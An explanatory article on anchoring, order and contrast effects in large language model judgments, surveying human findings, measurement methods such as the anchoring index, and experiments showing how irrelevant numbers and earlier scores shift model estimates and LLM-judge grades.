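# Anchoring, ordering and contrast effects in large language model judgments

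## What anchoring, order and contrast effects are and how they are measured

Anchoring, order and contrast effects are changes in a judgment caused by, respectively, a number mentioned beforehand, an item's place in a list, and the quality of the items next to it. Psychologists first described these effects in people, but they also appear in large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. Companies and researchers now use these models to estimate quantities, grade essays, compare answers and screen proposals. A language model used as a grader is called an LLM judge.

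In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) at the communications company Infobip had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the same piece of creative writing from 0 to 5 hundreds of times. When the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria, the average score was 5.00. The average fell to 4.80 when the prompt described the text as a revision, and to 4.358 when it also listed an attempt number and an earlier score between 1.0 and 3.9. The team chose this text because it showed a strong effect, so the drop is larger than a typical one.

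### The effects told apart

Suppose a teacher sees that a colleague has pencilled a 4 on an essay's cover, and gives the essay 5 out of 10 instead of the 6 it would otherwise have received. This is anchoring, the pull of a judgment towards an earlier number or verdict, called the anchor. An irrelevant number, such as a room number on the cover sheet, can in principle also act as an anchor.

If there is no pencil mark but the first four essays are excellent, a 7 for the fifth means the judgment has moved towards its context, which is called assimilation. A 5 means it has moved away, which is called contrast. The same four essays could produce either result, so the terms describe the direction of the shift, not its cause. Anchoring is a special case of assimilation, and *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, defines it that way for numbers. Researchers use the term threshold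 priming when the quality of earlier documents changes how strictly a grader judges the relevance of later ones to a search.

Position bias is a preference for an item because of its position, and it can occur even when the items don't differ in quality. For example, a teacher who has to pick the best of five equally good essays might tend to pick the one on top. Primacy means that what comes first has more influence, and recency means that what comes last does.

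A single grade of 5 isn't enough to tell these effects apart. An experimenter has to change one thing at a time, either erasing the pencilled grade to test for anchoring or replacing the four excellent essays with weak ones to test for contrast, while the fifth essay stays fifth. Position is harder to isolate because moving the fifth essay to the top also means the grader no longer reads the other four before it. A test of position alone therefore has to average over many arrangements of the other essays.

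### Findings on people

In the best-known anchoring experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in groups that had received a 10 and 45% in groups that had received a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

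A second experiment in the same article links anchoring to order. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who read 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who read the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students received no anchor and apparently made their own from the first few multiplications, so the order of the numbers determined the anchor.

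Expertise does not clearly protect against anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues describe a study in which trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average read a case file and a prosecutor's sentencing demand. A demand of 34 months led to sentences almost 8 months longer than a demand of 12 months did, although the judges knew that the "prosecutor" was a computer science student.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after correction for publication bias. But the same analysis finds weaker effects, or none, for random numbers and for numbers that just happen to be nearby. It also links incentives to smaller effects, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found that incentives did not reduce anchoring. Their wheel produced random numbers, so it belongs to the class of anchors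 with less consistent evidence. This matters when comparing a model's response to a random number with "the human effect".

*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) collects evidence on ratings given one after another in sport, courts, hiring and grading. In figure skating, performing one place later raises a skater's percentile by 2% on average. Researchers have found both assimilation and contrast in sports judging and in televised singing contests. In court rulings and loan reviews, a decision tends to be the opposite of the one just before it. This resembles contrast, but the gambler's belief that a run of similar outcomes must soon end would produce the same pattern. Memory also affects ratings, since people recall the first and last items best and tend to rate what they recall more favourably.

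Some of this dependence on order is sensible. A judge who has seen only two skaters knows little about the field and has reason to hold back the top marks. Wang and Pananjady prove that, under their assumptions, a rater trying to minimize the squared error in each item's reported rank should base the score on the item's position in the sequence and how it compares with the items seen so far.

Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. Three explanations matter most here:

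- Insufficient adjustment is Tversky and Kahneman's own account. People start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. If so, less time should leave estimates nearer the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, looked for this in four studies with 898 people and did not find it.
- Selective retrieval is the account that Mussweiler and colleagues favour. Asking whether the share could be 65% brings to mind facts that fit 65%, such as the size of the continent, and the estimate then rests on those facts. In one of their experiments, people who had compared the average price of a German car with 40,000 marks were quicker to recognise words like "Mercedes"; after 20,000 marks they were quicker with words like "VW".
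- Rational economy of effort treats the bias as a fair price. Each further adjustment costs time, so stopping early can be the best bargain available. Experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) support the idea that people adapt how much they adjust to a near-optimal balance of speed and accuracy.

People may also take the number as a hint, because someone who mentions a figure in conversation usually has a reason. This may well explain the effect of an asking price, though it cannot explain the effect of an openly random wheel.

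### How a language model produces a judgment

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Its input, called the prompt, contains the instructions, the item to be judged and any other text the user or software has added. For every token that could come next, the model computes a logit, a score on an unbounded scale, and converts these scores to probabilities. For a yes-or-no choice, the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

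Kapetanovic and colleagues recovered the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to each first digit when scoring the piece of creative writing. Without an earlier score in the prompt, "5" had a probability of 0.926 and "4" had 0.074. With an earlier score, the probability of "4" rose to nearly 1. Despite this reversal, the average score moved by only 0.64 because decimals follow the first digit.

A model bases its judgments only on its trained parameters and the prompt. A teacher grading a fifth essay cannot help remembering the first four, but a model's grade for the fifth can depend on them only if those essays, or their grades, are in the same prompt. Software often includes them, for example by keeping a whole conversation or attaching a revised document's history.

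Models also differ in their training. A base model is trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests, usually using human examples and ratings. A reasoning model has additional training to write out a long deliberation before it answers. Intermediate reasoning written by any kind of model is called a chain of thought. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) consider it likely that human biases pass into models during training, because both the original text and the later ratings come from people.

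*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) notes that LLM judges commonly use either pointwise judging, which rates one item alone, or pairwise judging, which picks the better of two. Batch judging rates several items in one prompt and so needs fewer calls. The format limits which effects can arise. Pairwise judging makes position bias possible because one item comes before the other. Batch judging adds neighbouring items of varying quality, which also makes assimilation and contrast possible. Pointwise judging removes the neighbouring items, but *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores for single answers still shift with the order in which the prompt lists the score levels, the labels of those levels and the reference answer.

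### How researchers measure a shift

Nearly all the evidence on models comes from tests that compare a model's answers to two prompts, which differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer. Malberg and colleagues, for instance, have a model play a marketing manager who chooses what share of a budget to spend on a promotion, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The control prompt asks only for the share, while the treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Each prompt goes to the model in a separate call, so neither answer can influence the other.

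The comparison isolates the anchor's effect only if the prompts are otherwise the same. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compares a sentence about a slot machine that shows a number with the same sentence in which a string of X's of equal token length replaces the number, so any difference must come from the number. In the GPT-4.1 case, the prompt with the earlier score also gained an attempt number, so the change from 4.80 to 4.358 reflects the whole block of added information and not the score alone. Whether the anchor is irrelevant also needs checking. Unlike a slot machine's number in a geography question, a previous grader's mark may carry real information about a text, and moving towards it may then be reasonable.

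One call per prompt is not enough, because the model chooses tokens partly at random. Suppose a judge gives a text a 4 in 60% of calls and a 5 in the other 40%. Two calls with the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time, so an experimenter who made one call with an anchor and one without would often see a difference even if the anchor had no effect. With 100 calls per prompt, chance typically moves the difference between the two averages by about 0.07 points, so a real shift of 0.2 stands out. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) advises researchers to run a task several times, report the variation, and set the number of runs by how uncertain the results are.

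Calling a model a hundred times on one essay shows how it judges that essay, but gives little information about how it judges others. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 valid scores on only 20 texts, so they computed their margins of error from the variation between texts. Averaging repeated calls also does not remove a bias that every call shares. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that averaging makes a score more stable but not more accurate.

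For numerical anchors the usual measure of size is the anchoring index, which goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first had a separate group estimate each quantity with no anchor, and then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. The index divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

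anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and full copying of the anchors would give 1. The index for the wheel of fortune is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. The index for the trial judges is almost the same, since their judgments differed by just under 8 months when the demands differed by 22 months.

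The index depends heavily on the question. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset on more than 2,000 people, repeats the United Nations question, this time asking for the number of African members, with anchors of 12 and 65. The mean estimates of 26.36 and 48.22 give an index of 0.41. In the same survey, anchors of 85 and 1,000 feet for the tallest redwood produced mean estimates of 165 and 839 feet, an index of 0.74. Two models can be compared on this measure only if they answered the same questions.

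When people and models estimate quantities that, unlike percentages, have no upper limit, such as populations or prices, they tend to err by factors, not by fixed amounts. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, therefore takes the natural logarithm of all four numbers before applying the formula. Jhang sets the anchors at the true value times 1.5 and divided by 1.5. If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and 66.7, and a model that estimates 110 and 95 has an index of (ln 110 − ln 95) / (ln 150 − ln 66.7) = 0.147 / 0.810, or about 0.18. The plain formula also gives 0.18 because the anchors are close together. The two versions give different results when the anchors are far apart. For anchors of 10 and 10,000 and estimates of 100 and 1,000, the plain index is 0.09 and the logarithmic index is 0.33.

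Published values of the index need careful interpretation. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) takes the absolute value of the index, which hides whether the estimates moved towards the anchors or away from them. It also counts an effect as obvious only if the index is above 0.4 and the difference is statistically significant. The wheel-of-fortune result would fall below that threshold. An index built from a high and a low anchor also cannot detect a shift that both anchors cause. In the GPT-4.1 case, the probability of the digit "4" hardly changed as the earlier score went from 1.0 to 3.9, so an index computed on that digit would be close to zero. Only a comparison with the prompt without an earlier score shows that the text lost marks.

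## How irrelevant numbers shift a model's estimates

Suppose a model reads "The slot machine stopped on 64" and then has to say how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The slot machine has nothing to do with Gandhi, so any systematic shift in the answer towards 64 is an error. Asking prices, expert opinions and earlier grades, by contrast, may deserve some weight. Openly irrelevant numbers shift the estimates of small models considerably but barely affect those of several recent models. This may be partly because newer models know more of the answers.

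### The SynAnchors experiments

For *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Yiming Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. They wrote a few examples by hand and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generate similar ones. Human annotators then kept questions whose answers models were unlikely to have memorized. For instance, they preferred asking how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter to asking how tall it is. The annotators looked up the true values on the web.

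In 40 of the questions, an unrelated number comes first. In one, the model reads that a phone has 514 notifications and then estimates how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter, which is about 15. The other 60 follow the wheel-of-fortune procedure, with a higher-or-lower question before the estimate. The numbers in these questions are between half and twice the true value, and nothing in the prompt marks them as arbitrary. A model could reasonably treat "Is it higher or lower than 2500?" as a hint, so only the 40 questions with unrelated numbers strictly test the effect of irrelevant anchors.

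The team tested eleven models and generally sent each prompt 100 times. For the comparison questions they used the absolute anchoring index, with the threshold of 0.4 described earlier. For the unrelated numbers they compared answers with and without the extra sentence:

relative change = average of |answer with number − answer without number| / answer without number

They counted a question as anchored if the relative change was above 0.2 and the two sets of answers differed significantly.

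| Model | Unrelated number: relative change | Unrelated number: questions anchored | Comparison: index | Comparison: questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.54 | 61% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.62 | 68% | 0.62 | 48% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.30 | 37% | 0.59 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.23 | 35% | 0.46 | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.23 | 34% | 0.61 | 63% |
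| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 0.33 | 45% | 0.39 | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.27 | 29% | 0.39 | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.16 | 20% | 0.48 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 13% | 0.34 | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.08 | 5% | 0.32 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.11 | 15% | 0.28 | 32% |

Unrelated numbers affected the two smallest models on most questions, but GPT-4o and the two reasoning models on at most 15%. These three models had a much smaller advantage on the comparison questions. GPT-4o was still anchored on 37% of them, although the two percentages come from different measures and aren't strictly comparable. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist anchors best. For unrelated numbers, only Qwen3's result supports this, because DeepSeek-R1 was affected on about one more question than GPT-4o.

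The relative change also overstates the effect of the number, because ordinary randomness produces it too. For example, a model might answer 100 in half of its calls and 150 in the other half, with or without an anchor. Pairing its answers at random gives relative changes of 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0 equally often, which average 0.21. The significance test keeps most such cases out of the count of anchored questions, but neither criterion requires the answers to move towards the number. The control prompt also has no slot-machine sentence, so some of the shift could come from putting any odd sentence before the question.

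When Jhang reused the 60 comparison questions for the 2026 experiment described below, 24 turned out to be unsuitable. Nineteen had no factual answer because they asked about things like personal preferences, and the other five had ambiguous units or doubtful answers.

#### Where the number acts inside the model

A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers, each of which updates the internal values attached to every token. Huang and colleagues searched the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for those in which the anchor matters. They first ran a prompt normally and stored all the internal values. They then added noise to important tokens, such as the anchor and the subject of the question, which disturbed the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but put back the stored values of one token at one layer. If this brings back the original answer, the answer depended on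 that token at that layer.

Restoring the anchor helped only in the layers before the middle, and generally less than restoring the subject of the question, so the team describes anchoring as shallow. This evidence comes from ten questions on one model, and another explanation is possible. By the middle layers, the model may already have passed the anchor's influence on to later tokens. Restoring the anchor itself would then no longer help, even if later layers contribute much of the anchoring effect. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, by Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, goes further by ranking individual connections inside the model.

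#### What the team tried as remedies

The team tested six remedies on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The most successful overall was instructing the model to set out its own criteria for an answer, ignoring any reference value, and then to answer again. This lowered the share of anchored questions from 35% to 25% with Llama, but the share stayed at about 40% with Qwen.

The same remedy backfired for unrelated numbers, raising the share from 29% to 33% in Llama and from 35% to 50% in Qwen. Telling the models to think carefully or asking them to reconsider their answer also raised the share in both. Adding background facts raised Llama's share to 62%, perhaps because those facts also contained numbers, such as the number of British households in a question about plastic waste. Only fine-tuning on answers given without anchors lowered the share in both models, and the reductions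 were small (from 29% to 25% in Llama and from 35% to 27.5% in Qwen).

### Why some answers move and others do not

Even in a weak model, the same kind of sentence changes some answers but not others. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, asked whether one can predict which answers will change. They randomly drew 50 factual questions, with their high and low anchors, from a public collection of anchoring experiments on people, and put each anchor into the slot-machine sentence from SynAnchors.

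The researchers tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three from the Llama family and three from the Qwen family. They used a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model from each family. A distilled model is trained to imitate the output of a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1. For each question, the researchers fixed nine candidate answers and computed the probability of each one, rather than having the models write answers freely. For Gandhi's age at death, the candidates were 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79, and the anchors were 64 and 79. Computing the probabilities directly avoids sampling noise, but it cannot show how a model would answer if it could give other numbers.

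#### Total variation distance

To measure how far an anchor changes these probabilities, Owusu and Feldman used the total variation distance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A value of 0 means that nothing has changed, and 1 means that all the probability has moved to other candidates. Here is an invented example with three candidates instead of nine:

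| Candidate | Without anchor | After "79" | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 78 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 79 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to 0.4, so the distance is half that, 0.2. A fifth of the probability has moved from one candidate to another. Halving the sum avoids counting that probability twice, once as a loss for the first candidate and once as a gain for the second.

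The distance doesn't show whether the estimates moved towards the anchor or away from it. In the example, the average estimate rises from 76.6 to 77.6, towards the anchor. If the probabilities after the anchor had been 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the distance would still have been 0.2, but the average would have fallen to 74.9. The researchers therefore checked separately whether the average moved towards the anchor.

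#### Certainty matters more than accuracy

Owusu and Feldman define a model's certainty as the highest probability it gives to any candidate before it sees an anchor, which is 0.6 in the example. They measure its accuracy by how far its average estimate lies from the true value. In a regression on all 600 observations (50 questions, two anchors, six models), answers that were one standard deviation more certain had a total variation distance about 0.04 lower. Once the regression included certainty, accuracy had no significant effect, so confident models resisted the anchor about equally well whether they were right or wrong. The main results also held in an extended test of 99 questions.

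When the models are analysed separately, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an exception, with the accuracy measure predicting the size of the shift in addition to certainty. The other five models show no significant effect of accuracy at the 5% level.

Some of the link between certainty and resistance to anchoring follows from how models convert logits to probabilities. Suppose an anchor adds 1 to the logit of one of two candidates. If both start at 0.5, the favoured one rises to 0.73, a gain of 0.23. If the favoured candidate starts at 0.05 and its rival at 0.95, it rises only to about 0.125, a gain of 0.075. The logit change is the same in both cases, but it moves about three times as much probability when the model is undecided. So the finding does not require a separate process for detecting and rejecting anchors when the model is confident.

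Certainty is still useful in practice because a developer can measure it without knowing the right answer. If a model spreads its probability over many values, irrelevant numbers in the prompt are more likely to shift its estimate. The measure seems to work better after further training. Certainty was clearly related to the size of the shift in the instruction-tuned and distilled models, but not significantly related to it when the two base models were combined. Within each base model, more certain answers still tended to move less, significantly so in Llama. The paper suggests that the two base models express confidence on different scales, which obscures the relation when their results are combined.

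#### High and low anchors

High anchors changed the probabilities more than low anchors did. This was true in all six models, and the difference was statistically significant in four. It was largest when the model was moderately certain. The regression controlled for certainty and accuracy, but not for how far each anchor was from the model's own estimate. For a quantity with no upper limit, a high anchor can be much further from that estimate than a low one, so the asymmetry may partly reflect the choice of anchors.

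The check on direction raises a bigger problem. Over all models and anchors, 82.5% of the shifts went towards the anchor, but the instruction-tuned models did much worse with low anchors:

| Model | Moved towards a low anchor | Moved towards a high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 92% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 50% | 86% |
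| Llama-8B, distilled | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen-7B, distilled | 74% | 90% |

For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, a low anchor was as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. The model's probabilities did change, but this looks like general instability after an odd sentence rather than anchoring. Owusu and Feldman acknowledge this problem. Their result on certainty therefore describes resistance to disturbance in general, and only partly resistance to anchoring.

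### Recent models and the problem of known answers

The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. In October and November 2026, Jhang tested six newer or more varied configurations: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort.

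The experiment has 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. It uses the logarithmic index explained earlier, with each anchor a factor of 1.5 away from the true value. Each anchor appears in two versions of the prompt. One version presents it as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asks whether the true quantity is higher or lower. The other presents the same number as coming from a reliable reference source, so any difference in effect must come from how the prompt describes the number.

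Jhang also varied whether a prompt asked for a single estimate or for five, each with a weight for how likely it is, and computed the weighted average of the five. In a probability question from another part of the study, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 1.925%. When a separate prompt asked for one number, the model answered 2%. The idea of averaging several estimates comes from research on people, whose repeated estimates can be more accurate when averaged. However, a model writes all five in one response, so the later estimates depend on the earlier ones.

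The table gives the average anchoring index for each configuration, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the random numbers.

| Configuration | Random number, one estimate | Random number, five estimates | Reliable source, one estimate | Reliable source, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.05) | 0.49 | 0.56 |
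| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.23) | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.42) | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | 0.34 (−0.18 to 1.06) | −0.37 | 0.60 |

Random numbers had almost no average effect on the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before collecting the main data, Jhang set 0.10 as the smallest index that would matter, and the interval for Sonnet 5.5 ends just below that threshold.

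The results for the other two models are far less certain. An index of 0.95 for Qwen3-8B would mean nearly full copying, but its interval runs from below zero to above 2. The main analysis uses only one call for each prompt, and the two anchors differ only by a factor of 2.25, so a single erratic answer can have a large effect. For example, if the two estimates for one question differ by a factor of 1,000, that question's index is about 8.5, which alone moves the average of 50 questions by 0.17.

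For the same reason, we can't tell from the data whether asking for five estimates helps. Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but the interval for the change runs from −1.99 to 0.77. gpt-oss-120b's index rose from 0.04 to 0.20, with an interval from −0.79 to 1.10. Both intervals include zero, so either change could be due to chance. For Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, the interval barely excludes zero, but the index was already so low that a fall of 0.05 hardly matters.

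#### When a low index shows only knowledge

A model that is certain of the height of Mount Everest will give the same figure after any anchor. Its index for that question will be 0, even if a random number would sway it when it is unsure. To check for this in advance, Jhang asked ten other questions without anchors in both answer formats. GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew the answer in 80% to 85% of cases, and Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for them. The figure was 70% for Sonnet 5.5, 40% for gpt-oss-120b and 15% for Qwen3-8B. Six of the ten questions came from SynAnchors, which was meant to use facts that models would not know, but newer models often know facts that were obscure to models in early 2025.

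Knowledge of the answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. On the same 50 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 had indexes of 0.43 and 0.49 when the prompt attributed the numbers to a reliable source, but the same numbers had almost no average effect when the prompt called them random. These two models therefore seem to give less weight to a number that is openly random. The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort provide no such evidence, because neither kind of anchor affected its single estimates, and knowledge of the answers alone could explain that.

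Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how knowledge affects anchoring by comparing real quantities with invented ones, such as those about made-up commodities. gpt-oss-120b had an anchoring index of exactly zero on real quantities but followed the anchor almost completely on invented ones. The same model can therefore appear immune or highly susceptible depending on the questions. Bose notes that following the anchor on invented quantities need not be an error, because a model that knows nothing about a commodity may sensibly use the only figure in the prompt.

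A good test therefore needs questions that the model can answer approximately but not exactly, and a number explicitly labeled as random in the prompt. Gandhi's age at death is a suitable question for a small model. Such questions are harder to find for the strongest models of late 2026, and existing question sets contain too few of them.

### Model, wording and answer format

Besides uncertainty, the choice of model and the design of the test affect the size of the effect. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports anchoring tests in 2,430 versions, which varied the model family, the general instructions, the question, the anchor's distance, the way the prompt delivered the anchor and how extreme answers were treated. The anchoring index ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. By choosing which versions to publish, a researcher could have reported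 human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. An index from one model with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about that model in general.

Models still differ when the task is the same. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a study of a pricing task, ran each model 20 times with each of two anchors. It reports an index of about 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. Each of the other models gave the same answer every time, whichever anchor it was given. This fits the finding on certainty, since a model whose answers never vary has probably put nearly all its probability on one value.

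*Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) finds that the wording around a number also changes the size of the shift. It compares four ways of phrasing the same number in prompts to three models that score images. When the number appeared in an abstract form, without context, it had no significant effect on one of the models, Gemma-4-E4B. Jhang's two descriptions of the same anchors made a larger difference to the shift for GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5.

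There is less evidence on how the answer format affects anchoring. In a pilot with four problems per condition, Jhang asked GPT-4o-mini for five estimates on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. After conversion to a common scale, the gap between its answers to high and low anchors fell from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. The pilot is too small to justify changing the scale without a larger test.

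### Which early findings still hold

When anchors affect models' estimates, they fairly consistently pull them towards the anchor. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found mostly shifts of this kind in six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, although Llama-2's estimates sometimes moved the other way. The typical shift was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, but the models answered several questions and the people only one. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), anchoring was the only bias tested whose average effect was in the same direction as in humans. The main exception to the overall pattern is the instruction-tuned models' response to low anchors.

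Stronger models are harder to anchor with openly random numbers. The claim that they are just as easy to anchor as weaker ones goes back to Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Answers were higher after the high hint than after the low one in 151 of 162 comparisons, but the hints were facts and expert opinions, which a careful reader might also use. In SynAnchors, an unrelated number had an obvious effect on GPT-4o's answers to only 13% of questions, and in Jhang's experiment random numbers barely changed the estimates of Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

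Huang and colleagues' comparison with people needs a similar restriction. They put the usual human anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most models are at least as susceptible as people. Six of their eleven models reached 0.4 on the comparison questions, but there the models were not told that the figure was arbitrary. None of the six was a reasoning model, and GPT-4o-mini was the only one from the GPT-4 family.

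## Offers, hints and earlier scores that look like evidence

Many of the numbers models encounter in real work come from people who may know something relevant, such as a seller's asking price, an analyst's forecast or an earlier grader's mark left on a document. In Jhang's experiment, such numbers influenced GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 far more than openly random ones did. Calling this greater influence a bias requires an argument, and that argument doesn't apply in every case, because the number may be informative.

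### When following a number is an error

The argument has three premises:

1. The user asked the model for its own judgment of the item.
2. The number carries no information about the item.
3. The model could have known this.

If all three premises are true, any systematic shift towards the number is a mistake, but if one is false, the shift may be defensible. For example, a user who wants the best available answer presumably wants the model to take an expert's figure into account. And if a number is worthless but looks genuine, the fault lies with whoever put it in the prompt. The table applies the premises to four kinds of number.

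| Number in the prompt | Did the user ask for the model's own judgment? | Is the number uninformative? | Could the model know that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number, labeled as random | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert's figure | Often not | Usually not | Only if the prompt reveals that the expert is unreliable |
| Seller's opening price | No, the task is to buy cheaply | No, but the seller has a motive to exaggerate | It can expect exaggeration, but not know how much |
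| Earlier grader's score | Yes, if the second score is meant as an independent check | Usually not, unless an experimenter chose it at random | Only if the prompt explains where the score came from |

Only the random number clearly meets all three conditions, so a model does not make an error merely by moving its answer toward the expert hints in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*.

The evidence reading does make a prediction that experimenters can test. A judge that treats someone else's score as evidence should average it with its own:

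new score = (1 − w) × own score + w × other score

The weight w depends on how reliable the other grader is. It is one half if both graders are equally good and make independent mistakes. The shift is w times the distance between the two scores, so the effect should grow with that distance and be almost zero when the other score is close to the judge's own.

A grader who reasonably treats an earlier score as evidence can still make a grading system less reliable. Suppose a company averages the scores of two equally reliable graders to reduce random error. If the graders work independently, the average has 50% of the error variance of a single score. If the second grader sees the first score and moves halfway towards it, the first grader's judgment gets three quarters of the weight in the average, and the error variance rises to 62.5% of that of a single score.

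A good experiment therefore varies how believable an anchor is, as Jhang's does. Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues presented a test set called AnchorBench at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026. According to Jhang, it also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and compares different ways they can enter a prompt.

### Earlier scores shown to an LLM judge

The GPT-4.1 example at the start comes from the largest of these experiments on LLM judges, by Kapetanovic and colleagues. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of "competent but not exceptional" quality, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark, using the three prompts from that example: no history, a revision label alone, and a full history with an earlier score. Each model scored each text 100 times per prompt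 at each of four temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its tokens), for a total of 192,000 calls.

The earlier scores were random numbers from 0 to just under 3.99. The team kept them below the pass mark because only texts that fail come back for another round in the workflow it had in mind. The table compares the prompt that includes the full history to the one that includes none.

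| Judge | Change in average score (95% interval) | Change in share of passes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.00) | −5.7 |
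| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.00) | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, although the drops for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B were tiny. Larger models were not clearly less affected, since in the Llama family the model with 3 billion parameters shifted most and the one with 8 billion least. The effect on pass rates depends on how many scores lie near 4.0. DeepSeek-R1's average fell slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B's, but Qwen2.5-7B's pass rate fell twice as far.

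The effect also varied by type of text. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by 0.28 to 0.34 points for creative writing, summaries and factual answers, but by only 0.05 for code review. Temperature made little difference.

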